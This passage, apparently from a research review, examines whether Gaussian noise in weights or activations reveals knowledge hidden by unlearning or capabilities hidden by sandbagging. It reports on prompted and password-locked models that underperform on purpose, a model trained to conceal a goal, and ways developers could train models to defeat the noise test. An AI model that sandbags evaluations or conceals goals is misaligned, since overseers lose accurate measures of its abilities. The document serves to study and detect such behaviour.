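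Doubling σ multiplies the second-order term by four and this limit by eight. For seven billion weights at σ = 0.005, the cube of the noise norm is about 73 million, so the limit is too large to be useful unless ρ is tiny. The limit covers the worst case, in which all of the noise lies along the directions where the curvature changes fastest. Zhang, Li and Ju's measurements show that the real error can be small.

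The tester can find where the approximation stops holding for a given model by measuring the average change in loss at σ and again at 2σ. While the second-order term dominates, the second change should be about four times the first. Once the ratio moves well away from four, the slope and curvature at the starting point no longer predict the change in loss well.

Disruption is most likely to happen beyond that point. A mechanism that withstands small noise but fails at some threshold may not show up in the derivatives at σ = 0. A positive trace therefore gives reason to doubt that very small noise will help, but it cannot rule out a rise in accuracy at a larger scale. Accuracy can also rise when loss does, because on a multiple-choice test it changes only when the top-ranked option changes, and a few very bad answers can push up the average loss.

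### Noise against RMU

Disruption is easiest to picture with RMU. When Dang and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, they altered only layers 5 to 7, and the random target vector at layer 7 had a length of 6.5. The other 29 layers kept their original weights, so whatever knowledge they hold is intact, but the three altered layers stop it from being used.

Noise in the altered layers moves the activations off their target in a random direction, not back to where they were. The answer returns only if the noise disrupts how those layers distinguish forget-set text from other text, so that they stop scrambling the forget-set text. Noise in the 29 unaltered layers can only damage the knowledge. A tester who knows which layers the unlearning changed would probably do better to add weight noise only to those layers, since the rest of the model would then stay intact even at much larger σ.

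Activation noise has the same geometric problem as weight noise, but to a lesser degree. Zephyr's activations have 4,096 numbers per token, so a random noise vector of length 60 has a component of only about 0.9 along RMU's direction, a seventh of the amount needed to cancel a push of 6.5. Noise added after layer 7 is also added to activations that are already scrambled.

The information survives the scrambling. Dang and colleagues computed an "unlearning direction" at each layer, the difference between the average activations of the unlearned and original models, and removed it from the unlearned model's activations. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 28.0% to 64.0%, against 64.5% for the original model. This attack needs the original model to compute the direction. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions is nearly orthogonal to that direction, so adding random noise can work only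 through some less direct effect.

### Noise against loss-based methods

Gradient ascent and NPO usually spread their changes over the whole model, so there is no small group of layers to target with noise. The best argument that noise could still disturb these changes is the shape of the loss. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) plots the loss of a model that had unlearned a collection of BBC news articles as its weights move along two random directions. The forget loss changes much more steeply than the retain loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning often holds only within a narrow neighbourhood of the weights, and that small displacements can bring the forgotten behaviour back.

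The curvature along a random direction averages tr(*H*)/*d*, so such a plot estimates the quantity that governs random noise, even though it covers only two directions out of seven billion. It is still a single case, and a steep forget loss helps the noise test only if moving away from the unlearned weights brings the right answers back rather than making them less likely. Wang and colleagues were also mainly concerned with rounding weights to fewer bits. Rounding shifts each weight by an amount determined by the weight itself, so the averages over random draws above do not apply to it.

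### Unlearning as noise in the activations

Dang and colleagues get a less encouraging result when they apply the same expansion to activations instead of weights. They model unlearning as adding a small Gaussian vector, with variance μ, to the activations of forget-set text. If the loss curves upwards around those activations, the average loss rises by (μ/2) tr(*H*), where *H* is now the Hessian with respect to the activations. They use this to argue that RMU, which moves activations, and NPO, which raises the loss directly, are roughly equivalent.

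In this picture, a tester's noise would raise the loss further. Independent noise of variance *s*² adds to the noise from unlearning, and the rise in loss becomes ((μ + *s*²)/2) tr(*H*). But this picture fits RMU only roughly, because RMU uses one fixed vector that is not small and is the same for every input. The calculation describes the average over many possible vectors, while a tester has to deal with the one that a particular model was trained on.

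To test the idea, Dang and colleagues measured how much noise changes each layer's behaviour on forget-set text. For a layer with Jacobian *J* (the table of how each output number responds to each input number), their noise sensitivity is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\,\frac{\|J(z+\xi)-J(z)\|^2}{\|J(z)\|^2}, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

averaged over the activations *z* of text from the WMDP biology forget set. A low value means that noise barely changes how the layer responds. At layer 8, just after the layer where they applied unlearning, the sensitivity was much lower in the unlearned models than in the original, for both RMU-type and preference-based methods. Across all the layers, the largest reductions were in the middle of the network.

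This is in tension with the idea that suppression is fragile, since the layers that changed most became harder to disturb. It doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' plot, because the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues moved the weights and recorded the loss, which is closer to what the noise test does. Dang and colleagues covered nine unlearning methods and every layer, but a layer can be insensitive by their measure because its inputs have grown so large that unit noise is negligible beside them. That need not make the wrong answers more secure.

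They also note that noise would lower the expected loss if the forget-set activations sat at a local maximum of the loss, where the Hessian is negative in every direction. (A negative trace would be enough.) They consider this unlikely, citing as evidence that the RMU-type models had a higher loss than the original model on the WMDP questions. But a higher loss doesn't establish the curvature at the point where unlearning stopped, and raising the loss could itself bring a model to a maximum. Measuring the loss of the unlearned models with and without added noise would be a more direct test.

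### Suppression that tolerates noise

Dang and colleagues then use noise in training. Their Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) adds a little Gaussian noise to the original model's activations on ordinary text at one layer, so the retain term trains the unlearned model to match slightly noisy targets. They intend this to keep a stray forget-set word in an ordinary question from disrupting the model's answer.

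The test of RNA used MMLU questions in which "SARS-CoV-2" replaced one of the wrong options. The original model scored 59.8%, the RMU model 47.3%, and the RMU model trained with RNA 52.3%. Accuracy on the unmodified questions barely changed. More noise helped up to a point and then did harm, which roughly fits the paper's theory, in which the probability that RNA cancels the disturbance never exceeds one half.

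RNA did not remove the knowledge, and Dang and colleagues do not claim that it did. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after three attacks. The original model scored 64.5%. Pruning zeroes the neurons that matter for unlearning but not for general ability, and the prompt attack searches for a prefix that draws out the answer.

| Attack | RMU | RMU with RNA | NPO | NPO with RNA |
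|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| Removing the unlearning direction | 64.0 | 59.4 | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| Pruning | 57.7 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| Optimised prompt prefix | 30.9 | 42.8 | 32.2 | 49.7 |

The prompt attack worked better on the RNA models here, although with other unlearning methods it sometimes worked worse. Fine-tuning gave more consistent results. Models trained with RNA relearned the forgotten material faster than those without it, with anywhere from five to 1,000 forget-set samples, and they also recovered more after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. Dang and colleagues think RNA makes relearning easier by smoothing the loss.

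RNA adds noise to activations on retain-set text, so these results do not show how the models would respond to weight noise on forget-set questions. Wang and colleagues' method is closer to that case because it perturbs weights. During unlearning, it perturbs the weights where the forget loss is sharply curved compared with the retain loss, which trains the model towards a flatter region where small weight changes affect forgetting less. They designed it so that forgetting would survive rounding of the weights, but flattening the forget loss would also reduce the effect of random noise.

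Even a developer who has never heard of the noise test could therefore end up with a model that still holds the knowledge but shows no accuracy bump. A developer who knows of the test could add Gaussian noise to the weights during unlearning and train until the suppression holds at every noise scale the tester tries.

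## What noise has revealed in models that hide capabilities

Most of the direct evidence on the noise test comes from sandbagging models, which are better test cases than unlearned models because the tester knows that the ability is there. Researchers tell a capable model to fail, or train it to, and can check what it is able to do by dropping the instruction or supplying a password. If noise does not raise such a model's score, the test has missed an existing ability, whereas an unlearned model's score may stay low because the knowledge is really gone.

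### Prompts, passwords and incentives

Tice and colleagues (December 2024, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025) made models underperform in three ways. They prompted some models to answer badly, which leaves the weights unchanged. They password-locked others by fine-tuning them to do badly unless a certain string appears in the prompt. Finally, they placed Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, in a setting that gave it a reason to score low without telling it to.

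Noise had a large effect on Mistral-7B. On WMDP questions, the model's improvement ratio φ was 2.481 with the sandbagging prompt and 1.045 in the standard condition. For the password-locked version, the figures were 3.12 and 1.01. The effect on Llama-3-8B was much smaller, with a φ on WMDP of 1.178 when prompted to sandbag and 1.074 otherwise. A tester without the standard figure for comparison could easily take 1.178 for chance. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the noise failed to disrupt the sandbagging or the prompt had barely lowered the model's score, leaving little to recover.

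A large φ can also overstate how much ability came back. A model instructed to answer wrongly can score far below the 25% that guessing gives on WMDP, because it recognises the right answer and avoids it. If its baseline is 10%, noise that merely makes it guess at random gives a φ of 2.5. That still exposes the sandbagging, since ignorance alone would not produce a score of 10%, but it would not mean that the model had started to answer correctly. Unlearned models usually score near 25% already, so random guessing would barely raise their scores, and a φ of 2.5 in one of them would be much stronger evidence of recovered ability.

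Luck is a poor explanation for the Mistral Large result. The model solved 20 of 30 problems (66.6%) without noise and all 30 in each of two runs with noise. If its chance of solving each problem had stayed at two thirds, a perfect run would happen about once in 190,000 tries. The baseline is uncertain with so few problems, but even a true rate of 80%, near the top of what 20 out of 30 allows, would give a perfect run only about once in 800 tries. The noise probably recovered everything the model had been holding back on those problems, though the evidence comes from one model and 30 problems.

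Tice and colleagues, who tried up to 100 seeds, also found that more seeds helped. Part of any such gain would appear even if the model were hiding nothing, because the best of many draws is usually better than the best of a few. Extra seeds are therefore useful only if the standard model gets them too.

A classifier built to tell sandbagging models from standard ones by their response to noise was right 96.2% of the time. This is better than expected from early work on the method. *An update on Sandbagging Detection through Model Degradation*, an early project report, describes a version that could not recover the original model's full performance, so the team was developing it as a warning sign of sandbagging rather than a way to measure ability. The project assumed that sandbagging is a more complex task than answering as well as possible, so noise would damage the sandbagging first.

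### A small reproduction

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes an independent attempt to repeat the prompted experiment, done as the final project of a training course called ARENA. The author tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model than those above, on the first 350 questions of GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems. The author prompted the model either to work carefully step by step or to be much less capable at maths than normal, then added Gaussian noise to every weight at five noise scales with ten seeds.

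Accuracy under the sandbagging prompt rose for some seeds and not for others, as in the larger study. When the model failed, it had mostly skipped the reasoning and guessed the final answer straight away. Where accuracy rose, the noise had made the model go back to doing the sums. Across all the noised versions, accuracy under the sandbagging prompt depended closely on how often the model skipped its working. With the normal prompt, it rarely skipped its working at any noise scale.

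That is a real recovery of ability, but it comes from flipping one early choice that determines everything after it. Some of the sandbagging model's failures were subtler. In a problem about a sea monster that rises once every hundred years, it did the calculation as if the monster came every year. In another, it read an ambiguous phrase about the price of cheese differently from the normal model. The author admits that calling this deliberate is speculation.

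*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* also reports that, for some noise draws, a small amount of noise made the sandbagging model worse, while a larger amount of the same noise made it better. Testers should therefore try larger scales even if accuracy falls at a small one. The author was not completely certain that the code kept the noise fixed while changing its size, so this needs checking. Small changes in the wording of the prompt also determined whether the model sandbagged at all, which makes results from prompted models hard to compare across studies.

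### Noise in the activations

One of Tice's co-authors later ran separate experiments that added random vectors to activations instead of weights. They added the noise at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared random vectors with vectors from an automatic search for small changes that have a large effect on later layers.

Noise worked in the easiest cases. In one, the prompt contained several solved maths questions in which a small square marked the correct option, followed by a new question in which the square marked a wrong one. The model usually chose the marked option and, when asked why, usually didn't mention the square. It mentioned the square more often with noise, but never when the prompt contained no squares, so the noise was not simply making it talk about squares. Noise also made the model more likely to describe Santa Claus as fiction to a user who claimed to be four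 years old, and to get sums right after being told to answer like a toddler who can't count. The searched vectors were more effective than random ones on the question about the square.

A password-locked maths model was much harder to unlock with noise. The test used 32 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems that need several steps of written work. When the model always picked its most likely next word (temperature 0), noise gave no improvement. When it sampled words in proportion to their probability (temperature 1), the best of 100 random vectors gave a small improvement. To build on these rare successes, the experimenter generated many answers with noise added to the model, then fine-tuned it on the good ones. This never really helped compared with the same procedure without noise.

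With the password in the prompt, the model kept solving maths problems until the noise became quite large, though it tolerated less noise in later layers. Random vectors small enough for the ability to survive still did not unlock it, so the suppression did not fail before the knowledge did. A later version of the vector search did better, raising a password-locked maths model's accuracy from 3% to 23%. Some directions in the activations therefore unlock part of the ability, but a hundred random draws are unlikely to land close enough to one.

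Noise did little better against a hidden goal. In a separate auditing study, researchers trained a model to pursue a goal and keep quiet about it, then asked it questions such as what might explain its odd behaviour. Without noise, about 0.1% to 0.2% of its answers revealed the goal. With noise in the activations of a middle layer, at the best strength they tried, about 0.7% did. That is about a fivefold increase, larger than almost any in Tice and colleagues' results. But an auditor would still have to read roughly 140 noisy answers to find one disclosure, instead of 500 to 1,000 ordinary ones, and recognise it among the nonsense that noise produces.

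One of those researchers gave reasons not to dismiss the method. They had tried only one way of placing the noise, adding a single random vector to every token. More importantly, they had trained the model specifically not to reveal its goal, so its silence may have been more like a reflex than a decision. Alcohol tends to impair people's planning before their reflexes, and noise might do the same to a model. This is only an analogy, but if it holds, noise may be a poor test for suppressed knowledge in unlearned models, because unlearning also trains an automatic response to certain material and involves no planning.

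### The auditing game

The most demanding test so far comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging ones. These two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on most tasks by imitating the output probabilities of a weaker model. Oak underperformed only on a hacking exercise, mostly by misformatting its commands so they failed to run. Its password was a two-space indent, instead of four spaces, in the tool descriptions in its prompt.

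The researchers added noise through LoRA adapters after the game was over, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. φ averaged 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 (spread 0.076) on tasks where it was performing normally. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but of little use for judging any one model. If the spreads are standard deviations and φ is roughly Gaussian, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 62% of cases correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The same team had previously seen φ of about 2 in models they had only prompted to sandbag.

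The ratios are low partly because the models were hiding little ability. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, Cedar scored 75% without the password and 90% with it, so unlocking it completely would give a φ of only 1.2. Noise reached about 1.25 on that task, which suggests that the best run recovered all of the hidden ability and that selecting the best run raised the ratio somewhat. However, noise also raised Cedar's scores when the password was present, usually by slightly less, so it improved the model even when no ability was hidden.

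This contradicts the idea that noise should never noticeably help a model already doing its best, unless the unlocked Cedar was not doing its best. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, an informal commentary by two of the study's authors, point out that a password lock has the same structure as ordinary under-elicitation, where a model underperforms because nobody has found the right prompt. In both cases, a change in circumstances improves performance. Noise may be revealing any such shortfall, whether or not anyone created it on purpose.

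Noise also did worse than fine-tuning on one correct worked example, which raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercise from 31% to 59% and Oak's from 28% to 64%. Both scores were at least as high as those the password produced. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models, in one case by ten points, so it was better at bringing out ability than at proving that a model had been hiding it. The researchers concluded that with great effort noise might have come close to these results, but with false positives.

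### Why the results differ

The table puts the main experiments together. Where two values of φ appear, the second is for the model or task without sandbagging.

| Source of the underperformance | Place of the noise | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Mistral-7B | Weights | WMDP, multiple choice | φ 2.481, against 1.045 |
| Prompt, Llama-3-8B | Weights | WMDP, multiple choice | φ 1.178, against 1.074 |
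| Prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Weights | Maths with written working | Rise for some seeds |
| Incentive, Mistral Large | Weights, by adapter | 30 problems | 66.6% to 100% in two runs |
| Password lock, Mistral-7B | Weights, by adapter | WMDP, multiple choice | φ 3.12, against 1.01 |
| Password lock, Llama-3.3-70B | Weights, by adapter | Reasoning, science, code and hacking | φ 1.094, against 1.038 |
| Password lock, maths model | Activations | Maths with written working | None at temperature 0, small at temperature 1 |
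| Training to hide a goal | Activations | Open questions | 0.1–0.2% to 0.7% of answers |

Weight noise has worked better than activation noise, but most of these experiments changed several things at once. The closest comparison is between two password-locked models. Adding noise to the weights greatly raised Mistral-7B's score on multiple-choice questions, while adding noise to the activations barely affected the maths model, which had to write out its solutions. The gap may exist because weight noise disturbs the whole model and activation noise enters at one layer. The difference in task could also explain it, as could the weight-noise sweep's greater number of draws and wide range of scales.

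The length of the answer probably matters too. On a multiple-choice question, the noise has to correct only one choice. If a written solution has ten steps and the noise leaves each with an 80% chance of being right, the whole solution is right about 11% of the time. The two successes on longer answers were with Mistral Large and the small Qwen model, which could already do the whole calculation and only had to start doing it. An unlearned model is therefore better tested with multiple-choice questions, such as those in WMDP, or with questions that have answers of one or two words.

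How the researchers taught the model to fail seems to matter more than whether they prompted or trained it. The auditing team reported φ of about 2 for prompted models and 1.094 for password-locked ones, which suggests that trained sandbagging is harder to disturb. Yet the password-locked Mistral-7B has the largest φ in the table. Cedar differs from Mistral-7B in size, in how much it was hiding, and in having learned to copy a real weaker model, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Cedar's training is the closest to what unlearning aims for, because a perfectly unlearned model would give the same outputs as the never-trained control, which is weaker on the forget set.

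### How far hiding resembles unlearning

There is a good case that unlearned models are closely related to models that hide capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* lists shallow unlearning as one way a developer could accidentally produce a sandbagging model, by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only stopping the model from showing it. Password locks and unlearning both use a fairly short round of fine-tuning on a finished model, and both can leave the original ability in the weights. Dang and colleagues' comparison of unlearning to a backdoor strengthens the similarity. A password-locked model shows the ability only when the password is present, while an unlearned model stops showing it when words from the forget set are present.

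Prompted sandbagging is the weakest analogy to unlearning. The weights have not changed, so the knowledge is as strong as before. The sandbagging depends on the model following an instruction throughout its answer, and noise only has to interrupt that. Mistral Large had a harder task, since it had to notice an incentive to underperform and act on it without being told to. An unlearned model has no instruction or plan to follow. RMU, for instance, simply disrupts the activations at one chosen layer whenever the text resembles the forget set. If noise works on sandbagging models because sandbagging is complicated, there is little reason for it to work on unlearned ones.

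Password-locked models are a closer comparison to unlearned models, but their training also protects the hidden ability. Oak's training data had about 21,000 examples of failing without the password and about 49,000 of succeeding with it, so fine-tuning trained the hidden skill more than twice as often as the failure. In unlearning, the retain set covers everything except the forgotten material, and no example rewards the model for keeping that material under some special condition. Knowledge that survives unlearning may therefore be weaker than a password-locked skill, and noise that breaks the suppression is more likely to break the knowledge too.

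There is also reason to expect smaller accuracy bumps from unlearned models than from password-locked models with the same amount of hidden knowledge. A password is separate from the question, so noise can disrupt a locked model's detection of the password without affecting how it processes the question. In an unlearned model, the trigger is the subject of the question itself, so noise that stops the model from recognising a question about a particular virus will probably also stop it from retrieving facts about that virus. There may be exceptions, because the parts of the network that detect the subject for suppression need not be the parts that retrieve the facts.

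Some unlearned models fail in a way that noise might easily reverse. The model in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* had mostly lost the phrasing that leads to a name, not the name itself. Its failure resembles that of the small Qwen model that skipped its reasoning. If noise can make one model start reasoning again, it might make another start the right sentence, and open questions would test this better than multiple choice.

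The failures in this literature apply to unlearning better than the successes do. A large φ in a prompted model shows that noise can break a kind of suppression that unlearned models may not have. The password-locked maths model certainly had the ability to solve the problems, but no random vector brought it out when the model answered at temperature 0. If noise also fails to improve an unlearned model's answers, that result doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

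## What noise has revealed in unlearned models

Researchers have used noise to test unlearned models less often than to test models that hide capabilities, and they have added the noise in different places. Some add it to an image classifier's input images. Others add it to the embeddings of particular words, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* added random vectors to activations, but only as a comparison for a computed vector.

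A search in October 2026 found no published study that added Gaussian noise at a range of levels to the weights of an unlearned language model, with or without a never-trained control, though one may exist. Dang and colleagues tried recovery methods on models unlearned with WMDP, but none of those methods uses random noise.

### Noise on the words to be forgotten

The layer-12 audit mentioned earlier comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* They call it ActPert, for activation perturbation. For the question "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?", it works as follows:

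1. Turn the question into embeddings and find the tokens that name the forgotten subject, here "Harry Potter".
2. Make *n* copies of the embeddings. In each copy, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ to those tokens only.
3. Run every copy through the unlearned model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average them.
4. Run the original question and subtract that average from its activations *A*:

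$$v = A - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{A}_i$$

5. Ask the original question again with clean embeddings, and inject *v* into the activations while the model writes its answer.

The noise therefore never acts on the answer directly. It serves to measure how the model's processing of the name differs from its processing of a blurred name. For small γ, the random parts of the copies largely cancel in the average, and with many copies what remains is roughly

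$$v \approx -\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where *H* now holds the second derivatives of each activation with respect to the name's embeddings. With enough copies, ActPert would give nearly the same *v* every time, so it is closer to a computed direction than to a lucky draw.

It is also unclear why *v* should help. Chen and colleagues based the method on work that contrasts harmful and harmless prompts to find a "refusal direction", then uses that direction to make a model refuse less. By analogy, the tester should subtract *v*, which would replace the activations with the blurred average and hide the name from whatever suppresses the answer. But "injecting" *v* sounds more like adding it, which would emphasise the name. That could also work, since *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* recovered knowledge by emphasising key words in the prompt.

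Chen and colleagues tested ActPert on three sets of unlearned models:

- A version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, with 35 questions.
- Versions of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors, with 16 short questions for the 1% split and 80 for the 5% split.
- Versions of Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini that had unlearned 10, 20 or 30 famous people, with questions about the same 10 people each time. This benchmark is RWKU, for Real-World Knowledge Unlearning.

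The unlearning methods included gradient ascent, NPO and rejection tuning, which trains a model to say it doesn't know. The score was a form of ROUGE, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer.

ActPert raised the scores of 11 of the 12 Llama-3 models, with an average gain of 0.064 across all 12. It raised the scores of eight of the nine TOFU models, by 0.028 on average. On Phi-3, it raised six models' scores and lowered six. The table compares ActPert with three other audits. One uses a prompt that tells the model to play an absolutely obedient agent, another supplies solved questions about the same subject, and the third searches for a string of characters that, when added to the question, makes the model answer.

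| Unlearned model | Before unlearning | No audit | Obedient-agent prompt | Solved examples | Searched string | ActPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 30 people, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.024 | 0.405 | 0.538 |
| Llama-3, 30 people, rejection tuning | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.399 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3, 30 people, NPO | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.746 | 0.941 |
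| Llama-2, Harry Potter | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.650 |
| Llama-2, TOFU 1%, gradient ascent | 0.726 | 0.503 | 0.346 | 0.555 | 0.243 | 0.590 |

Prompts worked much better than ActPert against rejection tuning, which makes sense because an instruction can override trained refusals. ActPert did best against gradient ascent and NPO, and it beat every other audit on seven of the 12 Llama-3 models.

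Five of those seven wins are hard to interpret because the unlearned model already scored higher than the original before any audit. In the NPO row, unlearning raised the score from 0.794 to 0.869, and ActPert then raised it to 0.941. Noise cannot recover more knowledge than the original model had, so something else must have raised the score. This version of ROUGE does not penalise extra words, so a longer answer can score higher without containing more knowledge. All 12 unlearned Phi-3 models also scored above the original Phi-3. The two clearer wins are the gradient-ascent models that had unlearned 20 and 30 people.

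### A rise and fall on TOFU

Chen and colleagues also varied γ on four TOFU models. This is the closest published result to a noise sweep on an unlearned language model.

| Unlearning method | No noise | γ = 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent plus matching the original on the retain set, 1% | 0.503 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.401 | 0.298 |
| Gradient ascent, 1% | 0.503 | 0.562 | 0.597 | 0.590 | 0.435 | 0.302 |
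| GradDiff, 1% | 0.525 | 0.532 | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.426 | 0.259 |
| Rejection tuning, 5% | 0.212 | 0.256 | 0.276 | 0.253 | 0.204 | 0.128 |

All four scores rise and then fall below where they started, as in an accuracy bump, but the rises are small. The best gain for gradient ascent (0.094) is about one and a half correct answers out of 16. The rejection-tuned model's best gain (0.064) is about five correct answers out of 80, but rejection tuning is also the method that a simple instruction undoes most easily.

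The gains also depend on how the model picks its words. The table uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. When Chen and colleagues instead sampled 50 answers per question and averaged the scores, the mean gain across the nine TOFU models fell from 0.028 to 0.006, and the gain for gradient ascent on the 1% split fell from 0.087 to 0.001. They describe the high sampling temperature as a setting for the other audits, so the comparison may not be exact. Still, it suggests that ActPert changed which word ranked first in a few close cases but barely changed how likely the model was to produce the answer.

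The layer mattered as much as the noise. At layer 6, all four models scored worse than with no audit. Layer 12 was best for the three models on the 1% split, while the rejection-tuned model did best at layer 18. Chen and colleagues' main TOFU results match the layer-12 scores in these sweeps, so they used the same questions to compare settings and to measure success, which tends to inflate the result. Most importantly, they ran no noise test on a control model never trained on the forget data, although training one on TOFU takes fairly little compute.

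The Harry Potter model certainly kept some of the knowledge, but showing this did not require noise. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts was, the model denied that there was such a character, yet when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it replied that he was the headmaster of Hogwarts. ActPert also extracted the name, but rewording the question was simpler and more convincing.

### Noisy pictures and a true control

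The closest existing use of random noise with a never-trained control comes from image classifiers. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, asked whether an unlearned network recognises slightly altered versions of a forgotten picture more often than a network that never trained on it. They call this residual knowledge. For a forgotten picture *x* with correct label *y*, it is

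$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]},$$

where *m* is the unlearned network, *a* is the control, and *x′* is a copy of the picture with random noise of size τ. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned network recognises the noisy copies more often. A ratio of 1 is what perfect unlearning would give, although two different networks can also reach it by having the same success rate.

They estimated the ratio by showing both networks the same 100 noisy copies of each picture. Their "norm" τ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. At τ = 0.013, a typical pixel changes by about three of its 255 brightness levels, too little to notice.

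The networks were ResNet-18s. The forget set was half of the airplane pictures, which came to 100 pictures in "small CIFAR-5" (five classes of 200 training pictures each) and 2,000 in full CIFAR-10. Hsu and colleagues report the share of forgotten pictures with a ratio above 1 for one unlearning method on each dataset. On small CIFAR-5 they used NTK, which estimates in one step how the weights would have differed without the forget set. On CIFAR-10 they used noisy gradient descent (NGD), which continues training on the retain set and adds Gaussian noise to every update.

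| Noise τ | Small CIFAR-5, NTK | CIFAR-10, NGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.006 | 5% | 5.25% |
| 0.013 | 11% | 8.5% |
| 0.019 | 26% | 9.3% |
| 0.031 | 48% | 6.95% |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that residual knowledge is widespread even under noise too small to see, but their accuracy results on the noisy forgotten pictures make this less clear. The next table converts their reported error rates to accuracy.

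| Network | No noise | τ = 0.0125 | τ = 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-5, original | 100% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Small CIFAR-5, control | 87.0% | 85.0% | 68.8% |
| Small CIFAR-5, NTK | 93.0% | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 100% | 99.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, control | 89.8% | 85.2% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, NGD | 86.4% | 49.9% | 9.1% |

Noise did not bring back forgotten answers in these networks. The largest rise for either unlearned network was half a percentage point, for NTK at τ = 0.003, and the control rose by 0.3 points at the same scale. Noise still exposes NTK's incomplete forgetting, because NTK loses accuracy more slowly than the control and its lead grows from 6 points to 10. This is probably because training on a picture moves it further inside the region that the network labels "airplane", so more noise is needed to push it out. A tester who looked only for a rise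 in accuracy would miss NTK's slower decline.

NGD shows almost the reverse. Its accuracy falls to 9.1% under noise that leaves the control at 73.3%, so on average it recognises far fewer noisy airplanes than a network that never saw them. Yet at τ = 0.013, 8.5% of its forgotten pictures still have a ratio above 1. Some of these could be chance, since two controls trained from different random starting points would each do better than the other on some pictures. Counting the pictures with a ratio above 1 when one control is measured against another would show how much of the 8.5% could be chance.

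The 0% in the first row of the table of shares is also odd. Without noise, the control got 13 of the 100 small CIFAR-5 pictures wrong and NTK got 7 wrong, so NTK must have been right on at least six that the control missed. The count probably leaves out pictures that the control never gets right, because the ratio would have zero in the denominator. Of those pictures, the ones NTK gets right are the best evidence of leftover knowledge. As noise increases, the control gets a few copies of the omitted pictures right by luck, the ratio becomes defined, and the pictures enter the count. This may explain part of the climb from 0% to 48%. Subtracting one success rate from the other would avoid the problem.

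Hsu and colleagues also prove a theorem about disagreement between the two networks. They assume a formal guarantee, in which the probability of any outcome differs between unlearning and retraining by at most a factor of e^κ, apart from a small allowance δ. With *d* values in each picture, the chance that the networks disagree on a picture, or on some altered version within distance τ, is at least

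$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\kappa}}\left[1-O\!\left(\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-2\kappa-(d-1)\tau^2/2}\right)\right].$$

The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. The paper describes disagreement as inevitable because the bracket approaches 1 as pictures get larger, but with κ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the whole expression is only about 3%. The proof also assumes that the networks already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, most of which don't look like anything.

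A proposed remedy, RURK, adds noisy copies of the forgotten pictures to the unlearning loss and trains the network to get them wrong. It brought the average ratio close to 1 for small noise and below 1 for larger noise. On CIFAR-10 at τ = 0.0314, the RURK network recognised 38.1% of the noisy forgotten pictures, about half the control's rate. A developer can therefore train a network to pass this test, and could similarly train a language model to withstand weight noise.

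### Random noise and worst-case noise

A tester can search for the worst possible change to an input instead of adding random noise. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this by following the network's gradients in small steps. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) uses PGD for its main results and reports that Gaussian noise gave consistent trends across unlearning methods.

That agreement concerns damage, not recovered knowledge. Ha and colleagues studied networks that had unlearned whole classes, and wanted to know how much this harmed the network's handling of similar pictures from other classes. Their score takes altered versions of the forgotten pictures and compares two sets of predicted probabilities:

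$$\mathrm{OU} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[D\big(\tilde p_{\text{original}}(x'),\; p_{\text{unlearned}}(x')\big)\right].$$

Here *D* measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, and the tilde marks the original network's predictions with the forgotten class removed and the rest rescaled. A high score means that unlearning changed the network a lot near the forget set. The never-trained control scored 0.238 on CIFAR-10, worse than seven of the nine existing methods tested, so a low score doesn't mean that a network has forgotten. One of those methods, Boundary Expand, scored 0.096, yet Ha and colleagues raised its accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 99.98% with an attack that used only five pictures.

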